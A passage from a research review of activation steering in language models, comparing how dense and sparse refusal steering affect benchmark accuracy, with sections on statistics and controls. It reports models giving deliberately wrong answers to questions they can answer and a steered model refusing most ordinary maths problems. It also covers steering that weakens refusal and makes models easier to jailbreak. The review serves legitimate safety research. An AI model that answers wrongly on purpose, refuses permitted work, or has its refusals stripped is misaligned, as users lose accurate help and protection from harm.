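A steered model can score lower because it refuses questions, even if it still knows the answers. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in their benchmark answers and found none, but the model that Xue and colleagues trained on refusals declined 96% of GSM8K problems. We can infer almost nothing about that model's mathematical ability from its near-zero score. Evaluations should count refusals separately and report accuracy both on all questions and on those the model tried to answer.

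A harder case is a model that gives a wrong answer instead of refusing, even though it knows the right one, as in the Anthropic experiment on "harm pressure" mentioned earlier. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they added a sentence saying that the user planned to do harm with the answer, the model often picked the wrong letter, and accuracy dropped to 48.1%. Turning down the refusal feature restored most of the accuracy, so the model still had the knowledge. The experiment did not steer the model towards refusal, but it shows that refusal-related activity can look just like ignorance on a multiple-choice test.

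Scoring software can also fail to recognize a correct answer. Bhandari and Wade found that theirs rejected some GSM8K solutions that ended in a bare number. Rescoring the saved outputs changed 1,644 answers from marked wrong to marked right. Before the correction, one of their Llama runs had appeared to lose too much accuracy to be usable. Steering changes how a model phrases its answers, so the software may misread steered answers more often than unsteered ones.

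Steering sometimes breaks the format of a model's answers. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), several rival methods made a model answer MMLU questions with fragments of web addresses when they steered every token. An operator would not want to use such a model, but these answers don't show whether it has lost the knowledge. Comparing the probabilities it gives to the four answer letters would help, since the correct letter may still rank highest among them.

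A model generating a long answer may never finish it. Bhandari and Wade limited each GSM8K solution to 512 tokens, marked unfinished ones as wrong, and reported how many there were. In a second experiment, they steered the length of the model's reasoning. In runs where fewer than 5% of outputs failed to end properly at steering strengths near the chosen one, GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 8 points. Where at least 30% failed, it fell by an average of 53 points. Most of the largest losses therefore came from runs in which the model was close to breaking down.

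The last false signal is a bias towards one letter, such as the preference for C that O'Brien and colleagues saw. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) similarly reports that steering models as they wrote multiple-choice questions sometimes changed which letter was marked correct without changing the meaning of the question or options. An evaluator can detect this bias by asking each question four times with the options rotated. A biased model will keep choosing the same letter even when the correct answer moves to another.

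The errors that remain after these checks are readable, complete but wrong answers, and these best support a claim of damaged reasoning. In one example from the same paper, the steered model kept the format of a trigonometry question intact but chose an answer that contradicted the equation.

### MMLU and TriviaQA on six models

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that steering for unrelated behaviours changes how often jailbreaks succeed. To check that steering had not simply broken the models, they measured accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short written answers. They steered six chat models with three vectors, each in both directions. None of the vectors was built for refusal, but the one for opposition to LGBTQ rights overlaps with the refusal direction, and it sharply increased mistaken refusals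 in the Qwen models.

The table gives the unsteered accuracy and the range over the six steered settings, in percent.

| Model | MMLU unsteered | MMLU steered | TriviaQA unsteered | TriviaQA steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
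| Llama 2 7B | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 | 47.0 | 43.3 to 46.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 32.6 to 33.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that steering preserves general capabilities, since the largest change for most models is under 5 points. Llama 2 is one exception, losing between 3.6 and 8.5 points on MMLU in all six settings. With the refusal-aligned vector, it lost 7.3 points when steered in one direction and 7.5 in the other, so the loss can't come simply from increased refusal.

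The largest change in the table is a 12.3-point gain for Qwen 7B, but steering probably didn't improve the model's knowledge or reasoning. Without steering, Qwen 7B scores 20 points below the smaller Qwen 3B, which suggests that there was already a problem with its answer format or the scoring, and that steering accidentally fixed part of it.

We can learn little from two other results. Gemma's MMLU score is below the 25% expected from guessing and is identical in every setting, so the test could not detect a loss. Each of the four Qwen models has the same TriviaQA score, to one decimal place, whichever vector is applied. Even harmless steering would normally change a few answers, so the steering may not have been active during that test, a possibility the paper doesn't discuss.

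### AIME and GPQA

Harder tests can go wrong too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (January 2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B that are more active on written reasoning than on other text. They amplified one feature at a time, with a push of twice its highest recorded strength, and tested the model on GPQA and on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students.

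| Feature | AIME before | AIME after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26.7 | 20.0 | 37.9 | 13.6 |
| Second | 26.7 | 10.0 | 37.9 | 20.2 |
| Third | 26.7 | 26.7 | 37.9 | 33.3 |

The paper's abstract calls these "minimal changes". That is defensible given that Ma and colleagues were asking whether these features improve reasoning, but a drop from 37.9% to 13.6% is a severe side effect.

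The 13.6% score on GPQA also looks like the result of more than lost knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing but always gave a letter would score about 25%. The percentages fit a test of 198 questions, on which 13.6% is 27 correct answers and guessing would give about 50. Guessing would almost never produce a score that low. Many of the answers were probably unreadable or missing, but confirming this would require checking the outputs.

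The AIME results are much less certain. The percentages fit a set of 30 problems, so the drop from 26.7% to 10.0% means eight correct answers fell to three. Even if the steered model lost exactly five problems and solved no new ones, five changes would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

### How many questions are enough

If a model has true accuracy p, its score on n questions has a standard error of

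√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 4.6 points for 100 questions and 1.9 points for 600. The usual 95% margin is about twice as large, so a score of 70% on 100 questions is compatible with a true accuracy from 61% to 79%. The difference between two separate scores is more uncertain than either score alone. If each score comes from a different set of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points, and a real loss of 5 points would usually go unnoticed.

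A paired test uses the same questions before and after steering. Most questions are easy or hard for both versions of the model, and they add noise to the two separate scores but not to the difference between them. Only the questions where the result changes matter. Let b be the number that go from right to wrong and c the number that go from wrong to right. The loss is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

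√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose a model answers 420 of 600 questions correctly before steering. After steering, it gets 45 of those wrong and 15 others right, so its total falls to 390 and its accuracy drops by 5 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.7 points, so the loss could easily be noise. The paired standard error, which is based on the change on each question, is 1.3 points, so the loss is nearly four standard errors from zero.

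Luo and colleagues used a paired bootstrap, in which they repeatedly drew questions at random from their results, with replacement, and recalculated the difference between two methods each time. For one 9-point difference on 600 GSM8K questions, their interval ran from 5.5 to 12.5 points. With independent samples, the interval would have been roughly 4 to 14 points.

Showing that there is no loss requires the whole confidence interval to lie within an acceptable margin set in advance. Failing to detect a loss is not enough. Bhandari and Wade set a margin of 3 points for comparing the losses from steering in compressed and uncompressed models. Their power analysis showed that a test of one model with 200 questions per condition had almost no chance of meeting this standard. For Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit compression, the estimated difference was 1.2 points, but the interval ran from −3.9 to 6.3.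 The 8-bit interval fit within the margin only when they pooled three models, where it ran from −2.6 to 0.7.

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems. If steering changes whether the model is right on one problem in ten, with right answers becoming wrong about as often as wrong answers become right, a paired comparison on the full set has a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. Showing that steering lowers accuracy by less than 1 point therefore takes more problems than GSM8K contains.

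### The controls

The most basic control is the unsteered model, run with the same prompts, numerical precision and scoring software. Precision is easy to overlook, but many people compress a model's weights to fit it on cheaper hardware, and this can lower accuracy. In Bhandari and Wade's experiments, storing the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in 4 bits cut its GSM8K accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering. Anyone who compared a steered 4-bit model with the original's published score would mistake that drop for an effect of steering. Luo and colleagues' 4-bit Gemma 2 27B solved only 12% of GSM8K problems without steering, and they sensibly left its accuracy out of their results.

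The second control is a random vector of the same size. If it does as much damage as the refusal vector, the loss probably comes from pushing activations that far in any direction. If it does much less, something in the refusal vector is interfering with the task. The control can also show that the intended effect isn't specific to the chosen direction. In *Ghost Hunt*, a direction built from a probe worked no better against backdoors than random directions did.

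A random control of "the same size" should change the activations by the same amount as the real intervention. Matching the number of features isn't enough. On Gemma 2 27B, disabling 1,600 random features produced a relative perturbation of 0.02, while disabling 1,600 chosen ones produced 0.28. It is also better to test several random directions than one, since a single direction may be unusually harmless or harmful. Yang and colleagues create a control vector by shuffling the labels on the training examples and then computing a difference in means as usual. This vector comes from realistic activations but has no consistent link to the concept. It is likely to be shorter than the real vector, so it needs rescaling before the two are compared.

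For steering with sparse features, a third control is to encode and decode the activations with the autoencoder without steering them, as O'Brien and colleagues did. If the software adds the reconstruction error back, the result should match the unsteered model almost exactly, and any larger difference points to a bug. For example, the library that Luo and colleagues used for their Llama autoencoder did not automatically apply the scaling and thresholds the autoencoder needed, and omitting any of these steps produces meaningless features.

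The comparison should include a plain system prompt, because most operators would try that first. On both Gemma models that Yang and colleagues tested, any activation method that had a stronger effect than their best prompting method also had larger combined side effects. On the larger model, one learned method added 1.3 points, on a 2-point scale, to the score for how clearly the text expressed the target concept, with an average loss of 0.12 on their normalised side-effect scale. The concepts tested were mostly neutral, and refusal might behave differently.

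### What MMLU and GSM8K still measure in late 2026

MMLU and GSM8K are too easy to rank the strongest models of late 2026. This matters less when measuring damage from steering, because a high score leaves plenty of room to fall. It is also less of a problem for the open models that most steering researchers use. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), three unsteered models scored between 65% and 78% on MMLU and between 82% and 90% on GSM8K.

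An easy test is insensitive to small losses. A strong model may solve school problems so easily that moderate damage doesn't change its answers, and it may have seen the problems in training. An unchanged score on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that steering did no harm, though a large drop is good evidence that it did. A harder test helps only if the unsteered model does reasonably well on it. AIME is a poor choice for Gemma 3 12B because the model gets only eight answers right without steering, so its score has little room to fall. A better test would have many problems, of which the unsteered model solves roughly half to nine tenths, and would include some that require long written solutions.

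Measuring this cost matters most for models that reason at length before answering, because their answers involve many steps. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested steering that makes Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B more likely to disclose in their written reasoning that they used a hint. Accuracy rose in some settings and fell in others, by 7 points at most. The share of degenerate reasoning, such as text that breaks down, rose by 2 to 3 points on average. Some kinds of steering can therefore do only modest damage to long reasoning.

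Bhandari and Wade had less success controlling reasoning length. Pushing towards longer reasoning gradually lengthened it until the models stopped finishing their answers. Pushing towards shorter reasoning cut the length by only 12% to 30% before the models produced nothing. The safe range also differed greatly between models, and on Mistral it ended about one step beyond the settings that worked. Neither study strengthened refusal, and Bhandari and Wade dropped refusal from their plans before collecting the data. A refusal vector might harm a long solution more than the vectors in either study, because at every token it pushes the model to stop helping.

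## Comparing dense and sparse steering at equal strength

The best comparison so far suggests that adding a dense refusal vector harms a model's capabilities much less than amplifying sparse refusal features to the same effect. In July 2026, Luo and colleagues used both methods to make Gemma 2 9B refuse more. When each method had cut harmful compliance from 91% to about 18%, the model solved 68% of GSM8K problems with dense steering and 51% with sparse steering, compared with 70% without steering. This is one experiment on one model, and the ranking of the two methods can change depending on what is held equal.

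### Why default settings can't rank methods

Many steering papers run each method at one strength and compare the results. The method applied more weakly then looks less harmful to the model's other abilities. Any method will preserve MMLU scores at a low enough strength, because at zero strength the model is unchanged.

Luo and colleagues first compared the two methods at their default settings, in experiments that weakened refusal. MMLU accuracy was 69% with sparse steering and 63% with dense steering. But sparse steering also had half the effect on refusal, so the comparison shows only that weaker steering does less damage.

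Their solution is to run each method at many strengths and compare only the points where something is equal. For a method at strength s, let T(s) be its effect on refusal, R(s) the relative perturbation, and A(s) the model's accuracy on an unrelated test. There are two ways to pair a dense strength s₁ with a sparse strength s₂:

- Matched effect: choose strengths so that T_dense(s₁) = T_sparse(s₂), then compare accuracy and perturbation.
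- Matched perturbation: choose strengths so that R_dense(s₁) = R_sparse(s₂), then compare the effect and accuracy.

Comparing methods at an equal effect on refusal shows operators how much accuracy a model loses for a given increase in refusal. Comparing them at an equal size of perturbation tests efficiency. If one method changes refusal more for the same disturbance to the activations, it may be acting on the mechanism behind refusal and little else. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a proxy. A small change can disrupt many computations, and a large one can leave intact those that a task needs.

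Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, gives a version of relative perturbation for steering vectors that is easy to calculate in advance:

η = |α| m / r

Here α is the steering coefficient, m is the vector's length, and r is the average length of an unsteered activation at that layer. Unlike α, η can be compared across layers and models.

Raj also offers a third kind of match, which fixes the cost. The experimenter sets a budget ε, such as 3 percentage points, and tries several coefficients. For each benchmark k, L_k(α) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A coefficient is acceptable if

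min_k L_k(α) ≥ −ε

and the experimenter picks the acceptable coefficient with the largest effect on behaviour. Raj then froze that choice and tested it on new questions, for seven behaviours (including refusal) in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With a 1-point budget, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within budget on the new questions. With a 3-point budget, 72.7% did, and with 5 points, 76.8%. A strict budget is therefore hard to verify. The three protected benchmarks were also all multiple-choice tests, and some settings that passed them still damaged other abilities.

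### One budget, one layer or thirty

Relative perturbation is straightforward when a method acts at one layer. When it acts at many, equal totals can hide very different interventions.

An imaginary model has 30 layers and activations of length 10 at every layer. It refuses a request if the activation has moved at least 2 units towards refusal by the time it leaves layer 15. Steering can add at most 3 units in total, a relative perturbation of 0.30.

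If we add all 3 units of steering at layer 15, the model refuses. If we spread the same total evenly across the layers, each layer adds 0.1 units. These additions accumulate in the residual stream, but by layer 15 they have moved the activation only 1.5 units, and the model answers. The other 1.5 units are added too late to affect refusal. Matching only the total would therefore make the first method look at least twice as good, though both methods add the same vector and differ only in the layers where they add it.

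The result also depends on how we combine the pushes into a total. The example adds them. If we instead took the square root of the sum of their squares, a total of 3 would allow a push of 3/√30, or 0.55, at every layer. The activation would then have moved 8.2 units by layer 15, and the spread-out method would look much stronger. Luo and colleagues report a relative change per token but don't explain how they combine the layers, so their all-layer figures are hard to compare with anyone else's.

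In a later experiment, they made both methods act at the same layer, which is simpler. They also matched the subspace, the set of directions in which a method can move an activation. Editing sparse features can only move an activation along combinations of those features' decoder vectors, while a dense vector can move it in any direction. They therefore projected the refusal direction r onto the subspace spanned by the decoder vectors and steered along the result, Pr. The coverage, ‖Pr‖ / ‖r‖, is the fraction of r's length that remains after projection.

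In the earlier worked example, r was (1, 2, 2), with length 3. If the features could change only the first two coordinates, Pr would be (1, 2, 0), with length 2.24, and the coverage would be 0.75. In the experiments, coverage was between 0.68 and 0.84, so the projected vector closely resembled the original. High coverage doesn't prove that the features specifically represent refusal, because a large enough set of features would cover most of any direction.

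Comparing dense and sparse steering at the same layer can also be unfair. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the best layer for steering depends heavily on the concept, so a test at one fixed layer can make a method look unreliable even when it works well at other layers. A same-layer comparison is the right way to test whether sparse features work better than a dense vector, but someone choosing between two complete methods should also see results for each at its own best layer.

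### Strengthening refusal on Gemma 2 9B

In the strengthening experiment, the unsteered model complied with 90.8% of the harmful prompts, leaving plenty of room to improve. Luo and colleagues build their dense vector by subtracting the average activation on harmful prompts the model answered from the average on harmful prompts it refused. This contrast is cleaner than the usual one between harmful and harmless prompts because both sets concern harmful subjects. For the sparse method, they rank features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors to this dense vector and amplify the top ones together, so both methods target the same direction.

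They ran each method at a range of strengths and interpolated the results to equal perturbations. All results in the table are percentages. Without steering, the model scored 70.0% on GSM8K and 69.2% on MMLU.

| Relative perturbation | Harmful compliance, dense | Harmful compliance, sparse | GSM8K, dense | GSM8K, sparse | MMLU, dense | MMLU, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 36.3 | 17.3 | 67.1 | 51.3 | 68.3 | 63.3 |
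| 0.30 | 29.1 | 11.7 | 67.5 | 39.8 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| 0.36 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 67.7 | 26.6 | 68.0 | 53.3 |
| 0.42 | 18.1 | 5.2 | 67.7 | 13.5 | 67.8 | 48.5 |
| 0.47 | 14.2 | 0.4 | 67.7 | 4.1 | 67.7 | 42.4 |

At a perturbation of 0.30, sparse steering cut harmful compliance to 11.7%, while dense steering cut it to 29.1%. But sparse steering also reduced math accuracy more, with GSM8K scores of 39.8% for sparse and 67.5% for dense. This comparison doesn't show whether stronger dense steering would have cut harmful compliance as much as sparse steering did, with a smaller loss of accuracy.

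Dense and sparse steering are better compared at settings that have about the same effect on harmful compliance. Dense steering at 0.42 left harmful compliance at 18.1%, and sparse steering at 0.24 left it at 17.3%. At those settings, dense steering lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MMLU, while sparse steering lowered it by 18.7 and 5.9. The dense method moved the activations 1.75 times as far but lost about an eighth as much accuracy in mathematics. So the size of a perturbation is a poor guide to how much it reduces accuracy, at least between methods.

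The gap widens at higher strengths. Dense steering at 0.47 left harmful compliance at 14.2%. Interpolating between the first two sparse rows suggests that sparse steering would reach the same level at a perturbation of about 0.27, with GSM8K accuracy of about 45%, 23 points below dense steering. At higher strengths, sparse steering almost eliminated harmful compliance, but by then the model could hardly do school mathematics. The dense results stop at 14.2%, so it is unknown whether a dense vector could do the same without losing too much accuracy.

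The paper gives no confidence intervals for this experiment, which used about 300 GSM8K problems. A 16-point gap is roughly four standard errors even if we ignore the pairing, so it is very unlikely to be noise. The small loss from dense steering is much less certain, and the true figure could be zero or several points. If we apply a 3-point budget to the averages, every dense row passes and every sparse row fails. Under Raj's stricter rule, which uses the lower end of the confidence interval, the dense rows might fail too, because 300 problems are too few to give a narrow interval.

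### Weaknesses of the experiment

Luo and colleagues make their own comparison at a fixed target, harmful compliance of no more than 30%. They report that dense steering reaches it at a perturbation of about 0.30 and loses 3 points on GSM8K, while sparse steering reaches it at about 0.24 and loses 19. But that sparse setting, the weakest sparse setting in the table, brings harmful compliance down to 17.3%, well below the target. A weaker one would have met the target with a smaller loss on GSM8K.

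Drawing a straight line from the unsteered model to the weakest sparse setting gives a rough estimate of the loss from sparse steering at 30% harmful compliance, about 15 points. The real loss is probably smaller, because losses grow faster as steering gets stronger. The comparison at about 18% harmful compliance is fairer and supports the same conclusion.

More seriously, the paper doesn't specify which layers either method acted on. In the rest of the study, sparse steering always acts at a single layer, and the standard dense method acts at all of them. If the same is true here, each row of the table compares steering concentrated at one layer with steering spread across all layers, which is the mistake the paper warns against.

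The matched-effect result doesn't rely on the perturbation figures, so it still shows which method did less damage to the model's capabilities for the same reduction in harmful compliance, but it doesn't show why. The sparse features themselves might have damaged the model's mathematics, or the damage might have come from steering strongly at one layer, in which case a dense vector there could have done the same. Testing the dense method at that layer would have distinguished between these explanations.

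The experiment also has no results for harmless requests. Two methods with equal harmful compliance could differ greatly in over-refusal, and a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the safety measure. Both methods kept the text almost fully coherent, so gibberish doesn't explain the lower harmful compliance. But coherence doesn't show that the model became better at choosing what to refuse.

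Finally, this is only one way to amplify sparse features. Luo and colleagues boost a group of them, but don't say how many in this experiment. The size of the group matters because lower-ranked features are much less closely linked to refusal. They found that features' responses to refused and answered prompts differed by an average of 0.53 standard deviations for the top 50 features, but only 0.13 for the top 800. A large group therefore consists mostly of features with little connection to refusal, and boosting them all would push the activation in many irrelevant directions.

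Other sparse methods steer fewer features. O'Brien and colleagues clamped a single feature, which reduced accuracy only slightly at a mild setting on Llama 3.1 8B, and Ding and colleagues strengthened only two. These methods might do better than the one in the table, but Ding and colleagues compared theirs mainly with other sparse methods, and He and colleagues compared their refusal feature with a random feature and an unsteered model, not with a dense vector. I therefore read the Gemma result as strong evidence against boosting a group of features chosen by similarity, but as weaker evidence against sparse steering in general.

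### How a lead became a deficit

The experiments that weakened refusal, also on Gemma 2 9B, show most clearly that layers matter. They are relevant here only for what they show about matching. Luo and colleagues compared the same sparse method with three versions of dense steering at three levels of perturbation. Each figure is the harmful compliance rate under sparse steering minus the rate under dense steering, so a positive number means the sparse method weakened refusal more.

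| Perturbation | Dense at all layers | Dense at the same layer | Dense at the same layer and in the same subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.094 | −0.034 | −0.006 |
| Middle | +0.104 | −0.058 | −0.037 |
| High | +0.066 | −0.286 | −0.204 |

The sparse method was less efficient at every level than dense steering applied at the same layer, and it trailed by 29 percentage points at the highest level. The same sparse method seemed clearly more efficient when compared with dense steering applied at all layers. All of these differences are statistically significant except the one of −0.006, and a second judge ranked the methods in the same order.

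The last column, where the dense vector could use only directions available to the sparse features, helps explain the deficit. With this restriction, the deficit almost disappeared at the lowest level, but about 70% of it remained at the highest. So at high strength, the sparse method did worse mainly because disabling features moved the activation less effectively within the same subspace than a single straight push did, rather than because it lacked suitable directions.

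Sparse steering at the highest level also left GSM8K accuracy 12 points lower than dense steering of the same size at the same layer. The dense steering was concentrated too, so concentration alone probably doesn't explain why sparse steering does so much damage, a question the strengthening experiment left open. This evidence is indirect because it comes from steering in the opposite direction.

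When the researchers matched the effect instead, sparse steering and all-layer dense steering differed by at most 1.5 points, well within the noise. Either method could therefore look better, or the two could look equal, depending on what the researchers matched.

### Do sparse methods suit removal?

Luo and colleagues recommend dense steering for adding a behaviour such as refusal and describe sparse steering as more surgical for removing one.

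Turning features down may be gentler than turning them up, because turning a feature off moves the activation by no more than the feature was already contributing and has no effect on tokens where it was inactive. Amplification has no such limit, and clamping a feature at a high value changes every token. This difference doesn't show that turning features down is better than dense steering.

The researchers' own results on Gemma 2 9B contradict that second claim. In the only comparison with matched layers, dense steering was more efficient at removal too, and at high strength it was less damaging. The evidence for sparse removal therefore comes from other models, where they compared it only with dense steering at all layers, the baseline that proved misleading on the 9B model.

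On Llama 3.1 8B, the sparse method led by 30 to 38 points at equal perturbation, but all-layer dense steering hardly worked on this model at any strength. Even at more than twice the perturbation of the strongest sparse setting, harmful compliance was only 5.7%. No pair of dense and sparse settings had equal effects to compare. The researchers attribute this to how Llama represents refusal. That is possible, but without a same-layer test we can't rule out that the dense method simply suited this model poorly.

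On Gemma 2 27B, even the weakest dense setting changed the activations about twice as much as any sparse setting, so the two methods were never tested at equal perturbation. At the next dense setting, only 16% of outputs were coherent. These results suggest that the dense settings started far too high, and that weaker ones might have closed some of the gap between the methods. There are also no usable accuracy figures for this model.

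After seeing sparse steering's heavy losses in mathematics and the disagreement between judges on Gemma 2 2B, Luo and colleagues warn against assuming that results from small models apply to larger ones. They ran the strengthening experiment only on the 9B model, so it doesn't show whether dense steering would preserve knowledge and reasoning equally well on Llama or a smaller Gemma.

### Matching the change in output

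Since a larger perturbation can do less harm, it makes sense to look for a better measure than the distance an activation moves. One candidate is how much steering changes the model's predictions on text that has nothing to do with the target behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the unsteered model's probability for token i and qᵢ the steered model's. Suppose the unsteered model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each. If steering changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, D is 0.22. If steering moves the activation a long way but later layers cancel the change, the probabilities stay the same and D is zero.

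In a follow-up, *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (August 2026) matched steering vectors to control vectors in this way, so that both disturbed unrelated text equally. If the steering vector still has more effect on the target behaviour, that effect is more likely to be specific to the behaviour. They tested 960 interventions on Qwen3 14B and found problems with two common kinds of control.

Random directions were nearly perpendicular to the real vector, which makes them easy to beat. The other controls were built like the real vector but with randomly flipped signs, and they often kept much of its direction. A quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. Every control whose effect exceeded the real vector's average had a cosine above 0.80, so it was nearly a copy. A vector that fails to beat such a control may still be specific to its target. Checking the cosine between a control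 and the real vector is worthwhile before drawing conclusions from the comparison.

Raj used controls of both kinds as well as controls matched by KL divergence, and the real vectors had substantially larger effects than all of them. That supports dense steering, but Raj didn't test sparse features. Nobody seems to have compared dense and sparse methods for strengthening refusal when matched by KL divergence. Such a comparison would be a useful addition to the Gemma experiment because it doesn't require deciding how to add up perturbations over several layers.

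### AxBench and the reply to it

The best-known contest between dense and sparse steering has nothing to do with refusal. In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making Gemma 2 models work a given concept into their answers, with 500 concepts taken from the labels of sparse features. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

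score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. This stops a method from winning by repeating the concept endlessly.

Sparse features scored 0.165 on average, dense difference-in-means vectors 0.239, and a plain prompt 0.894. The researchers attributed part of the sparse features' low score to their labels, which language models had written. If a label is wrong, steering with the feature may work perfectly and still produce the wrong concept.

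In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that better selection could rescue sparse features. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. Each feature acts as a detector for a tag. It flags a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the tokens, and its score is

2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

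where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. They set the weight w so that false alarms count heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. They dropped rare tags, removed features with a very low output score on Arad and colleagues' measure, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

They then clamped each feature at an individually chosen strength. They present this as an improvement on AxBench, which they say used one strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a separate strength for each concept. The difference in results therefore probably comes mainly from the choice of features and labels. In a further test that supports this, features that the new procedure selected did better than random ones even when both kept their original automatic labels.

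With tags from several of the sites, sparse steering of Gemma 2 9B scored about as well as AxBench reports for LoRA, a form of further training that adds a small number of new weights, but worse than prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score, the results got only slightly worse, so for these topics a feature that detected a subject well usually also made the model write about it. That is more encouraging than Arad and colleagues' finding that features rarely do both, although Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. They couldn't get sparse steering to work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

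The reply claims that sparse features can outperform simple baselines, but most of its comparisons use scores from different concepts. Its new scores for sparse features are for simple tags such as "baseball", while the scores for LoRA and the other trained or dense methods come from AxBench, which used its own, often more complicated, concepts. The reply reran only the prompting baseline on the simpler tags, and that score rose too, so difference-in-means and LoRA might also have improved. The reply shows convincingly that AxBench underestimated sparse features, but ranking them above dense vectors would require running both on the same tags.

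The two studies also choose concepts differently. AxBench starts with a concept and tests how well each method can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen search thousands of features for the ones that match some tag well, and test those. That is a reasonable way to find out what a dictionary contains, but someone who wants more refusals needs a good refusal feature, and the dictionary may not have one.

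### What these scores leave out

AxBench's scoring would also fail for refusal. A model that refuses a harmful request doesn't follow the instruction, so a judge who applied the rule strictly would rate instruction-following (I) 0, which would make the overall score 0. Testing refusal this way would require separate scores for harmful prompts, where the model should refuse, and harmless ones, where it should help.

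AxBench also doesn't measure knowledge or reasoning. Its only checks for side effects are whether the answer is fluent and whether it addresses the instruction, and a steered model can pass both and still be strange to use. In one example, Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a feature for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This answer scored 1.5 out of 2. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and openly acknowledge the method's limits for practical use.

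Yang and colleagues fill part of this gap with their broader set of tests, and they plot each method's side effects against its effect on the target over a range of strengths. Readers can use these curves to compare methods at any matched level of effect, not just one the researchers chose. However, the layer was fixed for all single-layer methods, so the results might change if each method used its best layer.

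They tested two ways of choosing a sparse feature, by its label and by how well it separates texts with and without the concept. Their main comparison across languages on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model leaves out methods that raised the AxBench score by less than 0.1, which excludes both sparse methods but not difference-in-means. This agrees with AxBench's ranking, as expected, since the models, concepts and scoring method are largely the same.

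Difference-in-means and sparse features both belong to the group of methods that did worst. Methods that train the intervention on examples of the desired output generally achieved the same effect with fewer side effects. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because training takes the model's actual behaviour into account, while an average difference or a ready-made feature does not. Wollschläger and colleagues take a similar approach, training refusal vectors with a penalty for changing ordinary answers. A fair test of these vectors would use the matched-effect comparison from the Gemma experiment, at the same layer as the difference-in-means vector and with harmless prompts included.

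## What happens when the push points away from refusal or somewhere else

An operator whose model refuses too many harmless requests may want to steer it slightly away from refusal. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested this with five methods on four models. The models still refused most plainly harmful requests, but they became easier to jailbreak in all 20 combinations of method and model. Steering with vectors unrelated to refusal can also weaken it.

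### Adding, subtracting and removing

Steering is commonly used to reduce a behaviour in two ways, and neither is the exact opposite of adding a vector. For example, if the direction for formal language is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and an activation is h = (2, 1), then the activation's position along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

| Operation | Formula | New activation | Position along v |
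|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Adding | h + 3v | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |
| Subtracting | h − 3v | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 |
| Removing the component | h − (h·v)v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Adding or subtracting a steering vector moves every activation the same distance. Removing the component along that vector instead moves each activation to zero in that direction, so the distance depends on where it started. An activation at position 6 would move down by 6, one at −1 would move up by 1, and one at zero wouldn't move. Removing the component a second time has no effect, but subtracting the vector again moves the activation further.

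The relative perturbation from removal can never exceed 1, because it equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and v. In the example it is 0.89, compared with 1.34 for adding or subtracting.

Zero isn't necessarily neutral, either. If informal emails average 1.5 along v and formal ones average 4, removing the component sets it to zero, which is less formal than a typical informal email. Experiments would be needed to tell whether later layers process the result as very informal or as a kind of activation that rarely occurs.

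*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports a symmetry between adding a refusal vector and removing its component, because the two change refusal in opposite directions. But adding the English vector reduced harmful compliance in Gemma 2 9B to 0% for most languages. Compliance can't fall below zero, so the rate can't measure any further effect of the vector, and the result doesn't establish that the two operations are equally strong.

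### Why opposite signs don't mirror each other

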